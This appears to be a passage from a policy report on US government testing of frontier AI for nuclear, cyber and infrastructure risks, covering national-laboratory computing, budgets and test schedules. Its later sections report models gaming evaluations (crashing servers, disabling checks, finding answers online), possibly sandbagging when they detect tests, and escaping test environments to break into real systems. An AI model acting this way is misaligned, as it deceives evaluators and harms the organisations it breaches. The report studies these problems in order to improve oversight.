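The test, run in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, which was not Anthropic's most capable model at the time and is now well out of date. Anthropic provided the model, and Pacific Northwest had the simulated plant and the people who understood it. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* concludes that neither could have done the experiment alone.

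More recent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practicing attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower, an OT-focused range. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck on the IT parts of the range.

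The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the model then became the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The ranges are still easier than most real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. A utility with good monitoring might stop the same attack early, but one that rarely checks its alarms would differ less from the simulation.

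The security company Dragos found that attackers had already used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help plan and carry out an attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that they seriously compromised the utility's IT systems and then tried to attack its OT. As on the Cooling Tower range, the route to the industrial equipment went through ordinary computers, so testers need to measure how well models can attack both.

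### Open testbeds and the NSA's classified benchmark

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA uses its classified benchmark to identify covered frontier models, while DOE wants utilities and their suppliers to learn how AI would behave in their own systems.

The results also go to different people. The White House order provides for sharing the classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not list utilities among the recipients. The order allows a local utility to get a covered model for its own defense, but the utility might never learn how the model performed on the NSA's benchmark. It could still use Stormbreaker to test whether the model worked well with its equipment.

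A classified benchmark can include unfixed software flaws and secret intelligence about how foreign governments attack infrastructure, neither of which a public testbed can safely reveal. The NSA may also see a model before its release if the developer agrees, whereas Stormbreaker's users can test an unreleased model only if its developer brings it to them. If the government relied only on the open testbeds, it could miss a dangerous new ability until after the model was released.

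The NSA's benchmark alone could miss dangers that depend on how people use a model. The order refers to "advanced cyber capabilities" without mentioning OT, though the classified tests may cover it. Even if they do, a model that falls below the threshold could become much more dangerous when someone gives it specialized tools, as the *CritBench* results suggest. A test of hacking ability also can't show whether an attacker could manipulate a utility's forecasting model, which may have no hacking ability.

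DOE's announcements of Mjölnir and Stormbreaker do not mention sharing results with the NSA. The two agencies could share them through the TRAINS Taskforce, which both joined in 2024. But a utility that tests its own model may not want the government to circulate a list of its weaknesses.

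## Supercomputers, classified networks and the laboratories' own AI research

Testing a finished AI model takes far less computing power than creating one, but a test that involves classified information needs a copy of the model on a computer the government has approved for classified work. The weapons laboratories have such computers but bought them mainly for research, so evaluators have to share them with scientists who use AI for other purposes.

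### How much computing a test needs

A language model consists mainly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights while processing trillions of words. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and computers only run the prompt through them to produce an answer.

A common rule of thumb shows how large the difference is. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for every token it reads or writes. For a model with *N* weights, *D* training tokens and *T* tokens in the test, the ratio of training to testing is:

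6*ND* / 2*NT* = 3*D* / *T*

Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a tester asks it 10,000 questions ten times each, with 2,000 tokens per exchange. The test uses 200 million tokens, so training took 150,000 times as much computing. The ratio does not depend on the model's size because *N* cancels out.

A single unit of a modern supercomputer could run this test. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says its new Lux machine has a top speed of 40 exaflops for running AI models, or 40 billion billion operations per second, across more than 500 units called nodes. If the model had 100 billion weights, one node working at 1 percent of its top speed would finish the test in about 14 hours. Each node has eight processors with 288 gigabytes of memory each, which together can hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight.

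Some tests need much more computing power. An agent that works for hours on a simulated power grid generates far more text than a model answering a quiz, and Oak Ridge's Photon tool used 1,920 processors to try jailbreak prompts in bulk. Those testing for nuclear risks might also want to simulate a weapon design that a model proposed, to see whether it would work. Much of the work done on the weapons laboratories' supercomputers is weapons simulation, so these machines may be more useful for checking a model's answers than for producing them.

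### Putting a model on a classified network

Questions typed into a chatbot over the internet go to the company's servers, so testers cannot use it for questions that contain Restricted Data. Instead, the company can let a laboratory install the model's weights on a classified machine, or a cloud provider can run a copy of the company's service on a classified network. NNSA's cloud system with Amazon Web Services can hold Restricted Data and could host such a copy.

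Installing the weights gives the laboratory a fixed version, so testers can repeat an experiment on the same model months later. If the company agrees, the testers can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A cloud copy is probably easier to update, and the company doesn't have to give the laboratory its weights.

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory chose to install the weights of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. The laboratory announced this in January 2025 and also planned to move Venado to a classified network for scientists at all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

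Venado dates from 2024. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), it has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine a general-purpose processor with one suited to AI, and 920 that have only general-purpose processors. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* puts its speed at around 10 exaflops. That figure must refer to the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, because a machine that could run scientific simulations at 10 exaflops would have ranked first in the world, and Venado ranked 22nd when Vox published the article in April 2026.

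In May 2025, OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. By August 28, the laboratory's Venado supercomputer was running o3 on the classified network. Vox reports that the move to that network took place in August, while the laboratory said only that it had happened earlier in the year.

Hand delivery works for a machine with no internet connection, but it's an awkward way to keep up with new models. OpenAI has released much more capable models since o3. To let testers examine each one before its public release, OpenAI would have to trust the laboratory with its most valuable unreleased weights several times a year.

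### What scientists use Venado for

Scientists at Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore ask the model questions from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model. Sandia already had a chatbot, SandiaAI Chat, which its staff have been able to ask sensitive but unclassified questions since May 2024 (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025).

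Los Alamos said scientists would use Venado for work that included studying how plutonium ages and ensuring "effective guardrails against biological threats." The weapons program has records from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last in 1992. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could help scientists use their secret data to develop a high explosive that is less likely to go off by accident, or weapon parts that are cheaper and safer to make.

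Venado also runs conventional simulations of how a weapon would behave under stress or with a defect. Those don't require a chatbot, so time on the machine is not a good measure of how much the laboratories use OpenAI's models.

Moving Venado to the classified network cut off civilian research projects that had been using it. Los Alamos plans two more machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. In July, NNSA (2026) said that a first server with the new type of Nvidia processor would arrive that summer for testing. The agency expected to fully deploy the two systems in 2027 and 2028, later than Vox's estimate of summer 2026.

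### Using a model is different from evaluating it

A weapons scientist who asks o3 about plutonium wants a useful answer, while an evaluator might ask the same question to find out what someone without a clearance could learn from the public version. The evaluator needs a planned set of questions, graders who know the correct answers and, ideally, a version of the model without safeguards. Scientists who use a model every day may notice that it is good at something dangerous, but they won't know how often it is right unless someone records and grades its answers.

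An evaluator also has to keep secrets away from the model. If o3 could search classified documents during a test, a correct answer might show only that it had found the answer in them. o3 does not permanently learn what scientists type, because running a model does not change its weights.

Retraining the model on weapons data would be a bigger problem, because testers could no longer tell what the public version had learned. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) calls for sustained investment to build "frontier-class AI models" for its own purposes from its experimental results, including unique data from weapons tests. Testing such a model would not show what information a commercial model had combined from public sources.

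There is little public evidence that Los Alamos has evaluated models on Venado. The planned work on biological guardrails comes closest, but it could mean either testing o3's safeguards or using o3 to design protections. Los Alamos's January 2025 announcement of the partnership mentioned earlier projects with OpenAI that had improved AI safety and assessed the o1 model's reasoning, but those came before Venado joined the classified network. The two organizations' best-documented evaluation, the proinsulin trial, needed a biology laboratory rather than a supercomputer.

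OpenAI also promised that researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used its models and advise on AI safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Such a review might prevent unwise uses of a model, but it does not measure what information the model can provide.

Still, Venado brings together most of what a nuclear evaluation needs: a company's model, a classified network, and weapons scientists who could grade the answers. NNSA may have run one there and, because of secrecy, probably would not have announced it.

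### The Genesis Mission

Venado is now part of the Genesis Mission, a much larger effort to use AI in research. President Trump launched the program by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put DOE in charge. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It pays for computers that testers could use and gives laboratory staff more experience with AI, though it is not a testing program.

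The program's central project is the American Science and Security Platform. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a system that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. Researchers use these to work on a list of national challenges, which has grown from 26 to 33. Seven of the original 26 concerned nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American.

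By October 2026, the program had 297 research projects at 369 institutions. The Department of Energy values the AI tools and computing from partner organizations at $2.5 billion. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads one project, GridFM 2.0, which is intended to simulate up to a billion power grid scenarios in 24 hours. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 larger awards totaling $159 million, including one for a detailed computer model of a fusion device.

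These figures show how much DOE has started, but not whether scientists have become more productive. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs wants closer public attention to Lawrence Livermore's part in Genesis because the laboratory uses its classified data, experiments and computers for nuclear weapons work.

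Lux is the program's first new supercomputer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) announced it in October 2025, together with a larger system called Discovery. Discovery will follow in 2028, according to StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. The table compares these machines with those at Los Alamos.

| Machine | Laboratory | Date | Hardware | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
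| Venado | Los Alamos | 2024; on a classified network since 2025 | 3,480 Nvidia chips | National security research |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 2026 | More than 4,000 AMD processors | Genesis research and paying users |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028 | Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform | One for weapons research, one for less sensitive science |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | 2028 | AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise system | Scientific research and AI |

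In November 2026, Lux entered the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place. It reached about 221 petaflops on the list's test, which uses high-precision arithmetic. AMD helped pay for Lux. The Genesis Mission gets half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year, and AMD and other paying users get the rest.

Paying users of Lux must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, about 12,500 times as much as the 14-hour test described above. Buying time on it would therefore make little sense for a small testing firm. DOE could use Lux for large unclassified tests of biological, chemical or cyber risks. Lux can handle export-controlled data but is secured only for unclassified work, so tests of nuclear risks that use Restricted Data have to run elsewhere.

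### AI agents in the laboratories

Gil said in December 2026 that DOE was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working toward a broader network of them, according to Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*. *Advances In AI for Science*, a DOE slide presentation on the laboratories' projects, describes several agents. Osprey, which helps operators control particle accelerators, runs at eight facilities. GridMind coordinates agents that analyze weather, outage risk and the state of the grid, then gives operators ranked recommendations.

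The laboratories have also built specialized models that work alongside conventional software. LUMINA, one of these models, screens about 42,900 grid scenarios in five minutes on one graphics processor, while a traditional program screens about 30 in the same time. Physics software then checks the scenarios that LUMINA rates as most dangerous. This catches false alarms but misses dangerous scenarios that LUMINA wrongly rates as safe. The laboratories reported these figures in a presentation meant to promote their work.

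Research tools like these are also possible targets. Before utilities rely on GridMind, DOE could use its Stormbreaker testbed to see how the agents respond to falsified weather data.

Automated laboratories are more relevant to the danger of chemical and biological weapons. In one project, the national laboratories combined AI-supervised chemical production with a robot that ran 180 tests in 48 hours of ways to separate rare-earth metals. The purpose was harmless, but such equipment could do part of the practical work that novices in the biology trials found hard. A tester who only questions a model would miss what it could do with a robot. The national laboratories have the equipment to test a model and a robot together on harmless materials.

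### Aires Tide

In June 2026, NNSA (2026) presented a test vehicle called Aires Tide as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. The three weapons laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City plant developed it with AI, 3D printing and the Venado and El Capitan supercomputers. In May, scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army test site in Utah, and NNSA reported that both tests succeeded.

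NNSA says this approach was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. It does not say how much of the improvement came from AI, and 3D printing alone could account for a large part. If AI did contribute much, Aires Tide would suggest that AI can substantially help trained weapons engineers, a group that the published uplift trials have not covered. But NNSA did not have a second team build the same vehicle without AI, so the project is weak evidence of uplift.

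### The AI Jam

On February 28, 2025, OpenAI organized an event where nearly 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying models from several companies, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic*. Anthropic expected them to use Claude for tasks in their own fields, such as planning experiments, searching the literature, writing code and analyzing results.

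An event like this can provide some evidence about risk, because a model that plans a difficult legitimate experiment well may also be able to plan a harmful one. Specialists can spot subtle errors that a general tester would miss, and their unsolved problems are less likely than exam questions to appear in a model's training data. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page lists assessments of models' scientific abilities as part of the department's work on AI security, alongside adversarial testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

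But the AI Jam was not designed to measure uplift or safeguards. The Hill describes no comparison group without AI, and requests for help with ordinary research are unlikely to trigger refusals. With so many participants, the organizers could have measured uplift among experts quite precisely by setting everyone the same task and giving a random half access to a model.

### Do company models make the laboratories a bigger target?

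Bringing companies' AI models into the laboratories creates a security problem that ordinary software does not, because the models' weights are worth stealing and the laboratories already attract foreign spies. CSIS argues that storing the weights at the laboratories could make a theft more damaging and the government's response more dangerous.

Classified nuclear systems run on closed networks, but the laboratories also have less restricted systems for research, data storage and cloud computing. CSIS worries that if companies develop valuable AI on those less restricted systems, a spy who breaks in to steal it might also find information related to nuclear weapons. US officials might be unable to tell whether the spy wanted a commercial model or was preparing an attack on the nuclear arsenal. They might treat an ordinary theft as a serious provocation and retaliate more forcefully.

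CSIS acknowledges that this danger could also deter some attackers, since a foreign government may not want to risk a nuclear crisis to steal software. But those attackers could target the laboratories' partners instead. CSIS points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data.

The argument applies less to Venado than to the Genesis Mission as a whole. Venado is not connected to the internet, and a thief who wanted o3 could have tried OpenAI's own systems. Lux has paying users, and the Genesis Mission includes hundreds of institutions, so attackers have more accounts to steal and more places to start a breach. The escalation argument is more speculative. CSIS offers no example of a government mistaking commercial espionage at a laboratory for preparations to attack its nuclear forces, though even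 a small chance of such a mistake would be serious.

CSIS also sees benefits in keeping the models close to the laboratories' data and computers. Scientists can use the models to look for problems in the nuclear stockpile and to detect cyberattacks. Evaluators with classified questions have an even stronger reason to keep the models close. The government depends on companies for the most capable models. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that the laboratory was not leading in AI, and that this had never happened before on such a large scale.

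To reduce the risks, CSIS recommends identity checks and strict approval for anyone who uses the American Science Cloud, the program's system for sharing scientific data, with the most sensitive data kept inside the laboratories. It also wants the government to designate leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more information about threats and faster help after an attack. A laboratory that only wants to test a model could also delete the weights afterward, but it couldn't then repeat the test on its own copy if someone questioned the result.

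## The staff, facilities, access and time that testing requires

Besides computers, a test needs specialists to judge the model's answers, a room where they can lawfully discuss those answers, and a developer who trusts them with its secrets. It also needs continuing funding, because new models keep arriving. Public budgets show some of these resources, but most of the figures combine model testing with other work.

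### People who know both weapons and AI

An evaluator who tests a model for nuclear risks must know enough about weapons to recognize a useful answer and enough about machine learning to get the model's best answer. A weapons designer who asks only a few poorly worded questions may underestimate the model's abilities, and an AI specialist may believe a confident but wrong answer. A laboratory can pair the two, but then both need clearances.

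The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which covers the budget year that began in October 2026, describes NNSA's plans to develop and retain nuclear scientists who can evaluate frontier models "at appropriate classification levels." NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science program leads the agency's work on how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. It also assesses improvised nuclear devices and stolen foreign weapons, with help from five national laboratories. NNSA does not appear to publish how many of these scientists test AI models.

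In late 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) was still working out how many AI staff it had. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) says that the personnel office had begun to identify and track AI positions and vacancies among federal employees. This tracking would miss most laboratory scientists, who work for contractors.

The Commerce Department's testing center has trouble recruiting too. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants to attract them for limited "tours of duty." The center has also looked for guest researchers and nonprofit partners to help with 17 tasks from the AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners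 to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

The think tank IFP estimates that each technical employee costs the center about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, the $10 million that Congress gave the center for 2026 would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts.

### What the budgets pay for

The table shows the budget lines closest to model testing. DOE's AI figures come from its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The testing center's 2025 and 2026 figures come from FedScoop, and its 2027 request comes from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

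| Budget line, in millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's nonproliferation account | 2,396.0 | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 |
| AI work within that account | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| AI work in NNSA's weapons account | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| AI work in DOE's energy security office, CESER | 33.5 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| All AI work at DOE | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |
| Commerce's testing center | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 |

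The large increase proposed for DOE's AI budget would do little for testing. About $1.2 billion of the 2027 request is for a new office that would pay for supercomputers and the Genesis Mission. The $52.4 million for AI in the nonproliferation account better indicates how much money is available to test AI models for nuclear risks, but it also covers other work, such as using AI to detect foreign weapons programs.

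NNSA's budget request rises by 29 percent, to $32.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. Nearly all the increase is for weapons, while the nonproliferation account would grow by 1 percent. Within that account, the counterterrorism program that includes Nuclear Threat Science would gain $152 million, so the other programs would lose about $130 million in total. The counterterrorism program's increase would also pay for emergency equipment, training, nuclear forensics and studies of how AI could help an adversary.

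CESER, which funds the Mjölnir and Stormbreaker testbeds, would have 47 percent less for AI in 2027 than it had in 2025. DOE says funding for AI-FORTS, the program behind the testbeds, would be only "slightly" lower, so most of the cut may come from CESER's other AI projects. The department also expects AI-FORTS to do more to counter hostile uses of AI.

The budget of Commerce's testing center would nearly triple if Congress approved the request for $28 million, or $27 million according to IFP. IFP estimates that a center would need $26 million a year to run only basic evaluations and $84 million to carry out all its tasks. A House bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but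 he withdrew an amendment to authorize that much. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Some of the existing money is temporary. In December 2025, NNSA began a $28.4 million project with money from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for modernizing government technology. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* says that NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats." But the project also has to pay for better wildfire tracking and a new version of a tool for assessing radiation emergencies. IFP reports that the same fund lent Commerce's testing center $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026.

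A law passed in 2025 provided another $115 million to speed up NNSA's national security work with AI, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Money like this can equip a test facility, but an evaluator considering a government job needs to know that the salary will continue in later years.

### Secure rooms and company secrets

Testers need secure rooms as well as secure computers, because a conversation about why a model's answer is correct can be classified. NNSA's 2027 budget request would fund such rooms at a training and operations center in Albuquerque. The center is for the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which responds to nuclear accidents and threats, so AI evaluators would at best share it. NNSA's counterterrorism staff already face "competing demands" on the agency's aging buildings.

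In late 2025, NNSA asked AI developers, cloud providers, universities and think tanks how they could help it develop and use AI in classified environments, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Responses were due in January 2026, five months before the agency announced its classified cloud system with Amazon.

Unclassified computing also has delays. In October 2025, DOE reported that its staff could not use many advanced AI services because the services were waiting for FedRAMP authorization, the government's security approval for cloud products. After approval, the department's own security procedures delayed access further. DOE also had trouble getting enough graphics processors. These problems concern DOE's office computing more than the laboratories' supercomputers, but they could slow an evaluator who needs the latest software.

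Developers can refuse access to models with reduced safeguards because their agreements with the government are voluntary. An agreement with one agency also may not give other agencies access. IFP found that CISA, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

Companies have some legal protection when they share a model. DOE's compliance plan cites federal laws that protect confidential business information, including data from cooperative research and development agreements, under which companies and federal laboratories work together. NIST has signed one of these agreements with the nonprofit OpenMined. A company that lends its model to Los Alamos will probably also want terms that bind the laboratory's contractor. If the parties agree in advance on terms for access, publication and deletion, they can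 reuse them for the next model.

### Why tests wear out

A good test can become misleading if its questions and answers appear in the internet text that developers use to train models, because a model may then do well by recalling them. Keeping questions private helps, but a tester who sends them to a model on a company's servers may reveal them to the company. Running the model on a government computer avoids this.

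Models that can use tools can cheat on a test in other ways. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI, the testing center's name at the time, used an AI tool to search its records of past tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers set it up. This includes *solution contamination*, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring system without doing the intended work.

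The clearest examples came from CVE-Bench, where a model has to attack a server through a particular known flaw. Some models instead overwhelmed the server until it crashed. In at least 4.8 percent of the records, a model succeeded by cheating this way. On SWE-bench Verified, where models have to fix real problems in open-source software, some looked up newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. Others disabled the checks that would have caught their mistakes. Models succeeded by each of these two methods in 0.1 or 0.2 percent of the records.

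Models found answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3 percent of the records from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. CAISI identified three cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5, one involving its o3, and none among the other models it examined. Four cases are too few to show that newer models cheat more. But British government testers later saw all five frontier models in one set of cyber tests try to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

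Cheating usually makes a model look more skilled than it is, but some forms could still help an attacker. Someone who wants to disable a water utility's server may not care whether the model exploited a subtle flaw or just crashed the machine. Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance whether they are measuring a particular skill or the ability to cause harm, and they need to record unexpected solutions separately.

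CAISI warns that reading every record by hand to find cheating can take too long and that spot checks can miss rare behavior. If an evaluator reads 20 records chosen at random, the chance of missing every case is about 37 percent at the CVE-Bench rate and 94 percent at the Cybench rate, by the same calculation as for the nuclear classifier's false alarms. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case at the Cybench rate, the evaluator would have to read about 1,000 records, which would take one person 21 working days at ten minutes per record.

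CAISI recommends using AI tools to search the records, closing loopholes in the tasks, and telling models clearly what they may not do. It also wants evaluators to agree on which tools models may use in each benchmark, since internet access gives a model an advantage.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It might refuse more requests than in ordinary use, or deliberately answer badly if its training has taught it that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. Either behavior could make a dangerous model look safe, and testers would not catch it by searching for suspiciously good answers. They can compare the model's behavior in an obvious test with its behavior in a realistic setting, but a secure test environment can be hard to disguise. A capable model may infer that it is being tested if, for example, a supposed utility network has no working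 internet connection and no other users.

These problems make testing more expensive than it first appears. IFP's estimate for the equipped center includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. IFP assumes that a finished set of tests can run for many years before it needs major updates, which seems optimistic for tests of agents, since they may need new tasks whenever models find new shortcuts.

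### Keeping a model inside the test

An evaluation meant to measure a danger can itself cause harm. In 2026, models under test at several AI companies escaped their test environments and broke into real organizations' systems. Some of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

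That October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance on preventing and responding to such incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents. According to Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the practices apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Government testers also need these versions most.

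The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. An event does not count if an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent was following someone's orders. Besides hacking, the definition covers moving physical equipment or making payments without permission, so the guidance is relevant to a laboratory that connects a model to a robot or a test grid. A *near-miss* is an event that could easily have become a control incident.

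Before a test, evaluators should give the agent only the access it needs, tell it clearly what is off limits, and use temporary computers they can discard afterward. If the agent needs a network, they should allow only approved connections and monitor all traffic. They should also block channels the agent could use to copy its own weights. NIST, NSA and CISA advise evaluators to assume agents will often find and exploit any mistakes in the setup, and to have a way to stop the agent quickly.

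During the test, evaluators should monitor the agent for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring itself works. According to Johnson, the guidance warns against relying only on other AI systems for this. Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, told Congress that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on such systems because there were too many records for people to read.

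If an incident occurs, evaluators should preserve evidence, shut the activity down and strengthen containment before they resume. They should then coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly. After an incident in a classified test, a laboratory might be able to publish very little of that information, even if other testers could learn from it.

Laboratories with isolated networks have an advantage because a model on a machine with no internet connection cannot break into an outside company's systems or look up answers online. But an isolated supercomputer can still contain secrets and other people's work. If evaluators shared Venado with weapons scientists, they would have to keep the AI agent they were testing out of the scientists' files and away from the machine's controls.

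Responsibility is also unclear when one organization builds a model and another tests it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. A laboratory and a developer can specify in their agreement who would shut down a test and who would report an incident.

### A 30-day schedule for one model

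The table shows an illustrative schedule for using the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows the government with a covered model. It assumes that the laboratory already has cleared staff, a prepared computer and an agreement with the developer.

| Stage | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 1–6 | Install the model, check that it works and test the containment |
| Automated tests | 7–11 | Run standard questions and agent tasks, with different tools |
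| Expert sessions | 12–20 | Have specialists question the model and follow up on worrying answers |
| Analysis | 21–26 | Grade the answers, look for cheating and repeat doubtful tests |
| Report | 27–30 | Write up the results, review them for secrets and brief the developer |

The schedule has no spare time. If an agent broke out of its test environment on day nine, fixing it could easily take up the four days set aside for the report. Four people working full time could read the 1,000 records from the earlier example in about five days, which would use most of the analysis stage. A month is long enough to look for warning signs and compare a model with earlier ones, but too short for an eight-week biology trial.

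The schedule becomes much harder to keep when several models arrive close together. Z.ai alone released two, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, in two months in the summer of 2026. If five frontier models from different companies reach the laboratory at 12-day intervals and one team tests them one at a time, the first report is ready 30 days after its model arrives, and the fifth 102 days after. The delay grows by 18 days with each model because a test takes 30 days and a new model arrives every 12.

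The laboratory could instead give each stage its own staff, who would start on the next model as soon as they finished with the previous one. The table compares the two approaches, counting days from the arrival of the first model.

| Model | Arrives | Report from a single team | Report with separate staff for each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| B | Day 12 | Day 60 | Day 42 |
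| C | Day 24 | Day 90 | Day 54 |
| D | Day 36 | Day 120 | Day 66 |
| E | Day 48 | Day 150 | Day 78 |

With a single team, the report on the fifth model is finished 102 days after the model arrives, more than three times the 30-day limit. With separate staff, every report is on time. But companies do not schedule their releases around testing. The expert sessions are the longest stage, at nine days, so even with separate staff, if two models arrived three days apart, the second report would be six days late. If all five arrived on the same day, the last report would take 66 days.

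A second group of experts would solve much of this problem, but they are the hardest people to find. Even if models arrived at regular intervals, one group would spend 45 of 57 days questioning them. Some specialists might also have to respond to nuclear emergencies, and NNSA expects its emergency team to have more planned and unplanned operations in 2027.

Testers could save time by running the automated tests on every model and holding expert sessions only for those that show a worrying improvement. This works only if the automated tests can detect the improvement. If earlier models already answered nearly every question correctly, or a new model deliberately did badly, the testers might skip expert sessions for the model that most needed them.

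### Models that companies keep for themselves

Most government testing, including the 30-day period, is tied to a model's release outside the company. A company could therefore use a model internally for months to write software or do research before the government would normally test it.

Fewer people can misuse a model that is kept inside the company, so its chemical knowledge endangers the public less than that of a chatbot with millions of users. But an employee could still misuse the model, a foreign government could steal it, or it could cause harm during the company's own tests. The escapes of 2026 show why NIST, NSA and CISA count incidents during development and evaluation as well as ordinary use.

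The government may also know too little to ask for such a model. IFP points out that companies keep much of what they know about frontier AI secret from competitors, and that officials rarely get detailed briefings. The October guidance asks companies to notify the government of incidents, but the government might learn of a powerful internal model only after an incident.

A developer can already offer an unreleased model for testing. The government and companies could also agree to test a model when its training ends or when employees first use it for real work. Testers would then see models earlier, including some that never reach the public. But they would also have more models to test, so a laboratory with one group of cleared experts would fall behind sooner.

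## Secrecy, independence and the laboratories' ties to AI companies

Most people who rely on the government's AI tests have no way to check them. A utility choosing an AI vendor or a member of Congress deciding on a budget may learn that a test took place, but not how the testers ran it or what the model did. The table sorts some of the best-known tests by how much the testers have published about them.

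| How much is public | Tests |
|---|---|
| Method and results | Los Alamos's proinsulin trial; CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| Summary figures only | NNSA's check of Anthropic's nuclear classifier; the DualChem chemistry scores; Oak Ridge's jailbreak runs with Photon; Pacific Northwest's attack on a simulated water plant |
| No results | NNSA's red teaming of Claude; the NSA's classified measurements of hacking ability; tests on DOE's Mjölnir and Stormbreaker testbeds |

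Testers generally publish less about more dangerous subjects. Participants in the proinsulin trial made a harmless protein, so Los Alamos could describe every step, whereas NNSA has not said whether its red teamers got anything worrying from Claude. Danger doesn't explain every gap, however. Testing whether false weather data can mislead a demand forecast involves no weapons secrets, but a utility or its vendor would have commercial reasons to keep a model's weaknesses private.

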